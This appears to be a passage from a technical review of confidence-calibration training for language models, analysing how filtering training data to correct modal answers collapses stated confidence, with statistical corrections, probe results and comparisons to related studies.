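In the training data, the odds of being right are the true odds divided by q. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule for any two-class dataset in which some examples of one class have been removed at random.

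| True chance of being right | q = 1 (keep all) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0 (keep none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |

Across each row, the training data makes the model look better, so a model that learned these figures would be increasingly overconfident. Within each column, the rows keep their order for every q above zero. AUROC depends only on that order, so a model trained at q = 0.1 could have a good AUROC despite terrible calibration. At q = 0, all four rows are the same, so the order is lost too.

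In practice, the ranking gets worse before q reaches zero. At q = 0.1, true chances of 80% and 90% become 97.6% and 98.9%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to just over one. A model can't learn these figures exactly, and when the gap is this small, a slight error can put two questions in the wrong order. The gap between low chances widens instead, with 1% and 2% becoming about 9% and 17%. Dal Pozzolo and his co-authors show that thinning a class can make a ranking better or worse, depending on where the true chances lie and how much noise the smaller dataset adds.

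(These figures describe whether the modal answer is right, while Cacioli's targets record how many samples were right. The two nearly coincide in that experiment because most items had ten right samples or none.)

The modal-answer filter also thins the data in an odd direction, by deleting the less common class. Dal Pozzolo and his co-authors explain that people usually thin the more common class, such as genuine card payments in fraud detection, because standard algorithms trained on lopsided data tend to put everything in the common class. The filter turned a nearly balanced training set, 55% right and 45% wrong, into one with a single class.

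### Statisticians can correct for thinning but not for removal

Statisticians have long chosen data according to the outcome. In a case-control study of a rare disease, researchers recruit people who have the disease and a much smaller fraction of those who don't, because a random sample would contain hardly any patients. Patients are then heavily overrepresented in the study, much as right answers are after filtering.

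Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can estimate odds ratios by fitting an ordinary logistic model to such data, as if they had followed a group of people forward in time. This works because the logarithm of the odds in a logistic model is β₀ + β₁x, where x is some feature and β₁ is its effect. Dividing the odds by q adds the constant −ln q to the logarithm, which changes β₀ but not β₁.

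Political scientists who study wars have the same difficulty. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. The paper recommends collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, and gives two ways to correct the results for this sampling. Both use τ, the share of positive cases in the population, and ȳ, their share in the sample.

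One way is to fit the model as usual and then subtract

ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

from β₀. The alternative is to weight the examples during fitting, by τ ÷ ȳ for positive cases and (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − ȳ) for negative ones.

Both methods work on Cacioli's counts if a developer keeps a random tenth of the wrong-majority items. Counting right answers as positive, τ is 1,107 ÷ 2,000, or 0.554. The sample has 1,107 right answers and 89 wrong ones, so ȳ is 0.926. The amount to subtract is 2.31, which equals ln 10 apart from rounding, so subtracting it cancels the division by 0.1. The weights are 0.60 for a right answer and 6.0 for a wrong one. Each wrong answer therefore counts ten times as much as a right one, which makes up for the nine in ten that the developer dropped.

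With the full filter, ȳ is 1 and 1 − ȳ is zero, so the amount to subtract is infinite and the weight for wrong answers requires dividing by zero. The filtered data also contains no wrong answers to weight. Similarly, a researcher who collected data only on wars could not tell what distinguishes them from peace.

Knowing how many items the filter dropped lets the developer roughly correct the average, but not the AUROC. If the model was right on 55% of the original questions, the developer could replace "95%" with "55%" everywhere, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

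King and Zeng stress that thinning must select items at random within each class. If a developer kept only the wrong-majority items with scattered votes, for example, the model would learn that wrong answers come from scattered votes and would learn nothing about confident errors such as "Sydney". King and Zeng also report earlier findings that equal numbers of positive and negative cases are often close to the best design. Cacioli's unfiltered set was already nearly balanced, so there was little reason to thin it.

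We shouldn't expect the correction to work as neatly for a language model, which is much more complicated than a logistic regression. The odds formula still applies to the training data, whatever model learns from it, but the guarantee that only β₀ changes depends on the logistic form. Even ordinary classifiers need recalibration after thinning. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* calls the uncorrected predictions "severely biased". Platt's scaling fits a second logistic model that converts the original predictions into better ones. It needs predictions that differ from one another, so it couldn't correct a model that always predicts 95%.

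### Why two-peaked data makes it worse

The filter would do less damage to a different set of questions, because Cacioli's data had two peaks, at zero and ten correct samples per question, and the filter removed one of them.

For contrast, an invented set of 1,100 items has 100 items at each of the eleven possible counts of correct samples. If the filter passes every item with six or more correct samples, 90 of those with five, 70 with four, 40 with three, 10 with two, and none with fewer, 710 items remain.

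| | Cacioli's data | Invented spread-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Items before and after | 2,000 → 1,107 | 1,100 → 710 |
| Share of the most common target | 48% → 87% | 9% → 14% |
| Label entropy in bits | 1.45–1.94 → 0.56–0.97 | 3.46 → 3.02 |
| Share of items with no right samples | 36% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Share with a right modal answer | 55% → 100% | 65% → 100% |

Bunching is no longer much of a problem. No target has more than 14% of the items, and the 100 items with ten correct samples outnumber the 70 with four by only 1.4 to 1, so even modest evidence that a question is hard could change the number the model outputs. Data like this therefore contradicts Cacioli's claim that removing low-confidence examples will always collapse the distribution and "guarantee failure".

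The other two problems remain. The 5% target is still missing, and the average sample accuracy has risen from 50% to 69%, so the training data still overstates the model's accuracy. Every answer in the training data is also still correct, so the model would have to learn what uncertain right answers look like and extend the pattern to wrong ones. That might work on the tungsten question, where the samples disagreed, but it would probably fail on the Canberra question, where the model gave the same wrong answer nine times out of ten.

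The sampling method also affects the peaks. At a temperature near zero, all ten samples would be almost identical, so nearly every item would have ten right answers or none. With a single sample per question, the answers to an item can only be all right or all wrong. The filter would then leave exactly one target, and Cacioli's description of near-zero entropy would be accurate.

The distribution may smooth out in larger models, as Cacioli suggests, but at least one somewhat larger model also shows strong peaks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* drew 50 samples per maths problem from Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1.0. It built each target from the share of correct samples on the problem and whether the particular response was correct. Of the raw targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never.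 This is a stricter test than Cacioli's, since 50 samples have to agree instead of ten.

The model trained on those raw targets behaved much like Cacioli's unfiltered one. Its three most common confidence figures covered 92% of its responses, but its AUROC was a respectable 0.817. Two-peaked data alone evidently produces a coarse but useful confidence signal, as long as the developer keeps both peaks.

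## How can the collapse hide a confidence signal the model already has?

A model's internal activity can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even when its stated confidence is the same for both. This was already true of Gemma 3 4B before Cacioli trained it. Filtered training then taught it to keep outputting "95%", which hides the signal in two ways. The output shows only the most likely figure, so nobody sees how much more likely that figure was on one question than on another. And a researcher who sees the training fail may attribute the failure to the model, when the data could only have taught it to repeat "95%".

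### The signal was there before training

Cacioli looked for the signal with six linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside the network (its hidden states) to predict whether an answer is right. Cacioli trained them on the 2,000 training questions and tested them on the 1,000 test questions. The probes covered three layers and two positions in the text. Cacioli also measured first-token entropy, which is how widely the model spreads probability across the possible first tokens of its response.

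| Signal in Gemma before fine-tuning | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Weakest probe (first layer, last token of the answer) | 0.619 |
| First-token entropy | 0.701 |
| Main probe (last layer, last token of the answer) | 0.805 |
| Best probe (middle layer, last token of the answer) | 0.837 |

The 0.805 is a fairer summary than the 0.837, because picking the best of six probes by their test scores biases its score upward. First-token entropy, which is computed without gold answers or training, still reached 0.701. This suggests that the probes find a signal the model already has, rather than create one from the gold answers they learn from.

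The probes had an advantage over the filtered fine-tuning run because they were trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. If the filter had been applied first, the probes would have had almost no wrong answers to distinguish from right ones.

Gemma's stuck output is typical of small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study, had already tested seven such models with the validity screen. All seven failed, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683. The weak ranking came from the few answers rated below the top of the scale. Still, stated confidence averaged over the models followed question difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Asking for one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", didn't help, and accuracy on the questions themselves fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

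### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Cacioli's model, produces the confidence it states. They found that the model forms its confidence while processing the answer, before it reaches any request for a rating. It stores the result at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when it has to state a figure.

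Their best evidence comes from moving the hidden state at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were still the same. In another test, they stopped the model from attending to the line break when it stated its confidence, and about 21% of its confidence figures changed. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

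The 27B model used both ends of the confidence scale and reached an AUROC of 0.71, so the output doesn't always get stuck. Its stated confidence also drew on more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to express it in the confidence they state. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right over 50 samples, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes' directions inside the network were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

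I would put more weight on the 0.80 than on the 0.04. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and the two probes used hidden states from different prompts. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions another way, the similarity was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for an answer, so the relationship depends on the prompt and the method. Their accuracy probe also uses hidden states from before the model answers, so it measures how hard the question is for the model and can't distinguish a lucky answer from an unlucky one.

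Part of the problem may be that some of the model's own components push its stated confidence up. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two 3B models and found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. Adjusting ten of them in Llama-3.2-3B cut its calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020.

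The adjustment may simply have moved the model's stuck confidence figure to a better value, without revealing a hidden signal. The adjusted model's Brier score was 0.161, about what a model would get by answering 20% of questions correctly and stating 20% confidence on every one.

All three studies used models that had not been fine-tuned on filtered data, and Cacioli didn't repeat the probes after the filtered run. The signal probably survived that run, since nothing in the short LoRA training on 1,107 examples favored erasing it, but this is an inference.

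### Stated confidence may track commitment instead

The idea of a blocked readout assumes that stated confidence is a poor report of correctness. It may be a better report of whether the model will commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. The probability of the answer token predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

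Some of that gap is expected. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with answer-token probability in the four models that don't write out their reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier paper with Kumaran as first author, also found that stated confidence adds to token probabilities in predicting when a model will abstain.

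The hidden states followed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe placed just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The correctness figure is well below Cacioli's 0.805, though it comes from harder questions and a different model, so the hidden states may not always contain a strong correctness signal.

Kumaran doesn't claim that stated confidence is uninformative, and it did predict correctness better than chance. But if this account is right, confidence training has to tie the stated figure to a different signal, which is harder than unblocking the existing one. Wrong-majority items then matter even more, because they include confident errors such as "Sydney", where the model's willingness to stand by an answer doesn't match the answer's correctness. The modal-answer filter deletes exactly these items.

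### The printed figure hides the probabilities beneath it

Suppose a model trained on filtered data gives "95%" a probability of 98% on the Paris question and 60% on the tungsten question, with the rest going to "65%" both times. Greedy decoding prints "95%" for both. The difference shows up in the expected confidence, which weights each possible figure *c* by its probability π(*c*):

E = Σ_c c × π(c)

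This gives 94.4% for Paris and 83% for tungsten. In principle, a model could print "95%" on every question, which would give an AUROC of 0.5, even if its expected confidence were higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one.

It is unknown whether this happened in the filtered run, because Cacioli reported only the printed figures. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They had Qwen3-32B, which had no confidence training, classify text and state its confidence. They then approximated its expected confidence from the probabilities of the digits.

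On each of four datasets, the model printed at most 12 different confidence figures, while expected confidence took between 630 and 2,227 different values, which made it easier to choose a cut-off. To reach 98% accuracy on a set of film reviews, a user had to reject 39.7% of the model's answers with the printed figures and 28.1% with expected confidence.

But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Breaking ties at random would leave AUROC unchanged on average, so the 0.009 gain means most of the new detail was close to noise. Gemma's output was more collapsed than Qwen's after filtering, which leaves more to uncover, but this result is a reason to expect little.

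The probability a model assigns to its answer can also carry a confidence signal. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compared this probability with stated confidence in three versions of models that answer questions about images. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69, while answer probability had 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98. Answer probability doesn't always work so well. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) examined MedGemma, a medical model that stated the same confidence figure 96% of the time. On the 937 tissue images where the researchers could read a probability for all nine possible labels, rejecting answers by their probability was worse than rejecting them at random.

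A developer might hope that later reinforcement learning would bring the signal out. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that a stuck output slows this down. If a model gives figure *i* a probability πᵢ, the training pressure on that figure's score is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that figure and J is the average reward. A figure that the model almost never states gets almost no pressure, however good it would be. When one figure has a probability of 99%, the pressures on all the figures add up to at most 0.02 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

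The paper's experiments suggest that there is an obstacle and that training can partly overcome it. During one run on Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't improve. On eight maths benchmarks, however, the trained model's AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

### A failed run can look like a limit of the model

In the unfiltered run, a 4B model learned to state useful confidence. Under Cacioli's pre-registered decision tree, the project should have stopped before that, after a filtered run on the same model with the same settings. The natural conclusion would then have been that a 4B model can't learn to do this.

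*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) similarly concludes, from an experiment with no training, that DeepSeek R1-32B has no latent information about its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives. On 270 questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered without reasoning first and 0.80 after a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

They did not examine its hidden states, so a score of 0.56 can't show whether it has an internal confidence signal. Gemma's stated confidence did no better before training, yet the probes found a strong signal. DeepSeek may be different, and reasoning clearly helps, but poor stated confidence only shows that the information didn't reach the output.

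### Why the usual safeguards missed the fault

A shuffled control, like the copy Cacioli trained on randomly reassigned confidence targets, is informative only if the shuffle changes most of the targets. If target *t* has share p(t), a shuffle leaves an item's target the same with a probability of about

Σₜ p(t)²

In the filtered data, "95%" has a share of 87%, so about 76% of the items (0.87²) keep the target they had. Without the filter, the two largest groups have shares of 48% and 36%, and only about 37% of items keep theirs.

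A better shuffle would hardly help. The filtered set has 963 items with a target of 95% and 144 with other targets, so any shuffle leaves at least 819 items (74%) with their original target of 95%. The real and shuffled training sets are therefore mostly identical, and copies of the model trained on them should behave alike.

Cacioli checked that the correlation between real and shuffled targets was below 0.05. That check can't detect this problem, because correlation measures whether the exceptions are the same items, not how many items have the same target in both versions.

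The AUROCs were 0.509 for the filtered run and 0.501 for the shuffled control. (The paper also reports 0.501 for the control in the unfiltered experiment, so both experiments may have used the same control run.) The shuffled control was useful in the unfiltered experiment because there was a large improvement to explain. After a failure, a researcher needs a positive control, which is data that should teach the skill if the model can learn it.

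Training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. In the unfiltered experiment, it ended up the same for the real and shuffled copies, although only one of them had learned anything useful about new questions. The loss is also an average over the tokens of both the answer and the confidence figure. With filtered data, a low loss is even easier to reach, because "95%" is nearly always the correct target.

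### Checks to run before and after training

Before training, three checks cost far less than the run itself:

1. Count the right answers, the wrong answers and each confidence target after the last filter. If there are no wrong answers left, a failed run says nothing about whether the model could have learned to spot them.
2. Add up the squared shares of the targets. If the total is well above a half, a shuffled control will change too little. Train a copy on an unfiltered random sample of the same size as well.
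3. Fit one probe to the full data and another to the filtered data, and test both on new, unfiltered questions. If only the first works, the filter is at fault.

The printed confidence figures are the first thing to check after training. Cacioli's screen rejects a confidence signal if more than 95% of the figures fall on the same side of 50%, or if there are fewer than three different figures. The first rule catches the filtered model. The second seems too strict, since a model that prints only "5%" or "95%" can still be useful.

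Next, calculate expected confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a simple way to get the probabilities: take the model's raw score fᵢ for each permitted figure and ignore all other tokens, so that

qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

This works if each figure is one token. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, a first digit of 5 could begin "5%" or "55%", so the developer should score each complete figure or train the model to write 5% as "05%".

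The next step is to measure the loss on the confidence figure alone, using new items selected in the same way as the training set. If the model's confidence doesn't depend on the question, its loss can't be lower than the entropy of those items' targets (entropy in bits is multiplied by 0.693 if the software reports loss in nats). A lower loss means the model has learned something about which figure goes with which questions.

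Finally, fit a new probe to the trained model. Every signal should be scored on the same answers, because fine-tuning changes the answers too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that even with the answers held fixed, the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better. If the printed figures are no better than chance, the other two signals help to locate the fault:

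| Expected confidence | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | Greedy decoding is hiding a signal that reached the output |
| Chance | Above chance | Training did not connect the internal signal to the confidence figure |
| Chance | Chance | The signal is missing, or it takes a form that a linear probe can't find |

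## Does leaving out wrong answers always ruin confidence training?

Leaving out wrong answers does not always ruin confidence training. One group left every wrong answer out of its training data and still got useful confidence ratings, although Cacioli argues that any filter that removes low-confidence examples guarantees failure. The group's data kept right answers that the model rarely gave and attached low confidence to them. Training can work if the confidence targets still vary with how reliable the model is on each question, and wrong answers are only one source of that variation.

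Keeping wrong answers may also cost less accuracy than developers fear, although this depends on which ones they keep.

### Right answers with low confidence

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, taught models to attach a phrase such as "high confidence" to their answers. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers each question many times. Hager and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from their larger models and 1,000 from their smaller ones.
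2. A script merges answers that differ only in things like capitals and punctuation, then counts how often each distinct answer occurs. An answer that appears n times in N samples has a frequency of f = n/N.
3. Isotonic regression converts frequencies into chances of being right. It compares all the answers with the gold answers and fits the best curve, c(f), that never falls as frequency rises.
4. Each c(f) goes into one of five equal bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
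5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the answers with these phrases attached. Every right answer goes in, and a setting limits how many different wrong answers each question can add.

Each distinct answer becomes one training example, no matter how often the model gives it. If the model gives the right answer 900 times and the same wrong answer 100 times, the training set gets at most one example of each from that question.

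Setting the limit to zero turns step 5 into the answer-level filter, which keeps a question if at least one sample is right. With this filter, the invented questions about Paris, the Suez Canal, tungsten and Canberra have nine distinct answers between them, and the fitted curve is 0% for frequencies of 10% and 20%, 33% for frequencies from 30% to 90%, and 100% for a frequency of 100%.

| Question | Frequency of right answer | c(f) | Training example |
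|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | 100% | 100% | Paris (very high confidence) |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 40% | 33% | 1869 (low confidence) |
| Element with atomic number 74? | 30% | 33% | Tungsten (low confidence) |
| Capital of Australia? | 0% | – | None |

All three remaining answers are right, but their labels still differ.

Hager and colleagues varied the limit for two small models, Instruct-T5 and FLAN-T5. They trained Instruct-T5 themselves and kept the 15 test tasks out of its earlier training. FLAN-T5's earlier training had included those tasks, with some of the same questions.

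| Wrong answers allowed per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-T5, AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Instruct-T5, accuracy | 52.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| FLAN-T5, AUROC | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| FLAN-T5, accuracy | 60.9% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.1% |

Instruct-T5 reached an AUROC of 0.723 when its confidence training included no wrong answers. This is far from the collapse in Cacioli's filtered run and higher than the 0.667 that Hager and colleagues got from the model's token probabilities.

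Adding three wrong answers per question raised AUROC by only another 0.034. Even this gain may overstate the benefit because accuracy also fell by 8 points, which raises the same doubt as the changed answers in Cacioli's unfiltered run. That doubt doesn't apply to FLAN-T5, because its accuracy barely changed, but there was also little gain in AUROC.

### Why the labels did not collapse

A right answer with a low frequency usually comes from a question the model mostly gets wrong. Training on "Tungsten (low confidence)" therefore teaches the model to express low confidence on similar questions, including ones it will get wrong.

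The order of the steps matters just as much. Hager and colleagues fitted the curve to all the answers and dropped the wrong ones afterwards, so the wrong answers still affected the labels in the run that left them out of the training text. A developer who dropped them first would have only right answers to fit. The curve would then be 100% at every frequency, and every example would be labeled "very high confidence".

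Questions with no right sample, such as the Canberra question, do disappear when the limit is zero. Hager and colleagues don't report how many they lost, but it was probably few. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, ten samples will all be wrong about 90% of the time, while 1,000 samples will all be wrong about once in 23,000 tries. Also, nine of the 15 tasks were multiple choice, where a model that guesses will pick the right option fairly often.

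Cacioli's data, with ten samples per question and no answer options, was much more vulnerable to filtering. The answer-level filter would have removed the 729 items with no correct sample. Of the 1,271 items left, 76% had a target of 95%, compared with 87% under the modal-answer filter, but the 5% target would still be missing. The success with Instruct-T5 is therefore poor evidence that a gentler filter would have made Cacioli's run succeed.

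It refutes the idea that confidence training needs wrong answers in the training text. It is a weaker test of Cacioli's claim about removing low-confidence examples, because some of those examples remained.

### Modal answers with no gold filter

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach to wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and trained each model on its modal answer, whether right or wrong. Gold answers affected only the confidence target, which was

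ĉ = a(s) + ε

Here s is the agreement rate, and a(s) is the share of questions with that agreement rate whose modal answer is right. The last term, ε, is random noise of up to 5 percentage points either way. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options, an agreement rate of 80% might give a target of only about 35%.

They did discard some questions, but they chose them by agreement rate. Unanimous answers were so common that they would have dominated the training set, so Steyvers and colleagues removed many of these until the most common agreement rate was at most 20% more frequent than the next. This made the data harder. The share of right modal answers on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 46% to 23%, which means that roughly three-quarters of the answers in that training set were wrong. (Both figures are low for GSM8K because the models had to give a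 bare number with no working.)

Dropping unanimous questions at random does far less damage than the modal-answer filter. It leaves the share of right answers among the remaining unanimous questions about the same, so a(s) still holds. The modal-answer filter keeps only questions whose modal answer is right, which raises that share to 100%.

The table gives the results before and after training, on new questions from the same dataset.

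| Model | Questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 30% → 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 21% → 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 49% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 38% → 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 29% → 28% |
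| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 64% → 64% |

Across the three GPT-4.1-mini tests, accuracy changed by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The rise in AUROC therefore can't come from the model giving worse answers that are easier to sort, which was a serious worry with Cacioli's result. The calibration figures call for a little more caution because Steyvers and colleagues thinned the test questions in the same way as the training questions. This gave the models an unusually hard mix, and an overconfident model looks worse on hard questions.

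### Varied targets must match their questions

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether random variation in the training targets helps. Without the noise term, the targets were much less varied, and the trained model stated 12 different confidence figures on TriviaQA, compared with 81 for the model trained with noise. But AUROC over the three datasets was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without, so the noise didn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error was also similar, at 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without.

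A developer could therefore pass a label-entropy check with useless data. Suppose they applied the modal-answer filter before calculating a(s). Every remaining modal answer would be right, so a(s) would be 100% at every agreement rate. Adding the noise, capping the result at 100% and rounding to whole percentages would then give targets from 95% to 100%. Their label entropy would be about 2 bits, but none of that variation would relate to the questions.

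Cacioli's control showed that shuffled targets have the same fault. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) gives some indirect support from a different task, in which confidence training was meant to make a model reason more efficiently. With shuffled targets, token use changed by −0.1% in one test and +4.0% in another, so the reduction in token use disappeared.

In a second ablation, Steyvers and colleagues used the raw agreement rate as the target, without converting it into a(s). AUROC hardly changed (on GSM8K it was 0.79 without the conversion and 0.76 with it), but calibration error on GSM8K rose from 0.04 to 0.37. The conversion mostly preserves the order of the questions, so it should affect calibration much more than how well the confidence figures rank answers.

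Hager and colleagues got a different result from a similar test. Llama 3.2 3B reached an AUROC of 0.784 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, when its targets came from the fitted curve, but only 0.680 when they came from raw frequencies. The likely reason is that the targets are grouped into only five bins. Raw frequencies of 85% and 100% both become "very high confidence", whereas the fitted curve might put them in different bins.

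Together, these experiments suggest that what matters is how a filter affects informative variation in the targets. Even the modal-answer filter might do much less harm if the data were less two-peaked than Cacioli's and the targets were calculated before filtering, but none of these studies tried that.

### What the training teaches about unfamiliar questions

Even if right answers alone can teach useful confidence, a study of ten open models suggests that adding wrong-majority items helps, mostly on questions similar to the training data.

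Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained each model to predict the probability that it would assign to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This probability measures sample accuracy without repeated sampling. The training data included questions that the models got wrong. On topics held out of training, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with true accuracy, though part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated figures.

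They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

Con = 1 − H(p) ÷ log M

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. On the Canberra question, a model committed to "Sydney" would score close to 1 for concentration and close to 0 for accuracy.

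On held-out topics in MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, most models' predictions correlated more strongly with concentration than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the correlation was 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions it consistently got wrong, even though its training had included plenty of such errors.

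On arithmetic, the same model's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). But the held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training data had easy additions and harder multiplications, so the test was fairly familiar. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models science and medical questions, their predictions again followed concentration. Across individual questions, too, predictions leaned more towards concentration when the question was less like the training data (r = 0.49).

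On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models learned to follow concentration early. They learned the true accuracy of the training questions later, and this later learning didn't carry over to the held-out topics.

This suggests that the part of confidence training that transfers best to new subjects is something like a model recognizing when its answers to a question are scattered. Right answers with varied agreement rates might teach that well. Wrong-majority items are needed to teach a model that it is confidently wrong about a particular subject, and that lesson may not transfer far beyond the subject. This would explain why Instruct-T5 gained so little from added wrong answers. However, Yax and colleagues didn't test any filter, they used multiple-choice questions with no reasoning, and their trained models could only predict accuracy, not answer questions.

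Steyvers and colleagues found modest transfer to other datasets. After training on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions, and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions, but calibration error on TruthfulQA grew from 0.10 to 0.18. The hard training mix may have made the model underconfident on TruthfulQA, where it was right about 80% of the time.

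Training on one dataset was less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.75 to 0.71 after training on maths problems alone.

Changing the form of the question was an even bigger obstacle. Steyvers and colleagues also showed the models two questions at once and asked which one they were more likely to get right. Training the models to give a confidence figure for a single question didn't improve these comparisons, or vice versa. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks worked better than training it on either alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the medical questions. Joint training also improved Llama's single confidence figures, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after comparison training alone. These models didn't learn a general awareness of their own knowledge that they could express in any format.

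### Must accuracy pay for better confidence?

Adding more wrong answers to Instruct-T5's training data seemed to improve discrimination but lower accuracy. All four trained versions were still more accurate than the token-probability baseline, which had an accuracy of only 38.7% and seems to use the original model's answers. Training on right answers taught Instruct-T5 how to do the tasks, and adding wrong answers reduced this benefit.

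Hager and colleagues' method of building their data probably made the reduction larger than necessary. They count each distinct answer once, so a question the model originally got right 90% of the time can contribute one right answer and three wrong ones. Three-quarters of the examples for that question would then train the model on answers it rarely gave.

Steyvers and colleagues used each question once, with the modal answer, so the wrong answers in their data were ones the model was already likely to give. This would explain how GPT-4.1-mini kept exactly the same accuracy after training on GSM8K data that was about three-quarters wrong. It also means that the training didn't teach their models the right answers, so there was no accuracy gain to lose.

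Confidence training can reduce accuracy for reasons other than leaving out wrong answers, and in two cases those reasons caused most of the loss. FLAN-T5 had a baseline accuracy of 65.7% and lost about 4 to 5 points in every run, including the run trained without wrong answers. Cacioli's Gemma model lost about as much accuracy with the filter as without it.

Hager and colleagues trained their larger models with at most one wrong answer per question, and the results were mixed. The table compares these models before and after training, using the same prompt.

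| Model | Questions | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.548 → 0.743 | 61.3% → 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SocialIQA | 0.545 → 0.784 | 68.5% → 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B | MMLU | 0.587 → 0.693 | 63.7% → 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B | SocialIQA | 0.539 → 0.632 | 72.1% → 71.2% |

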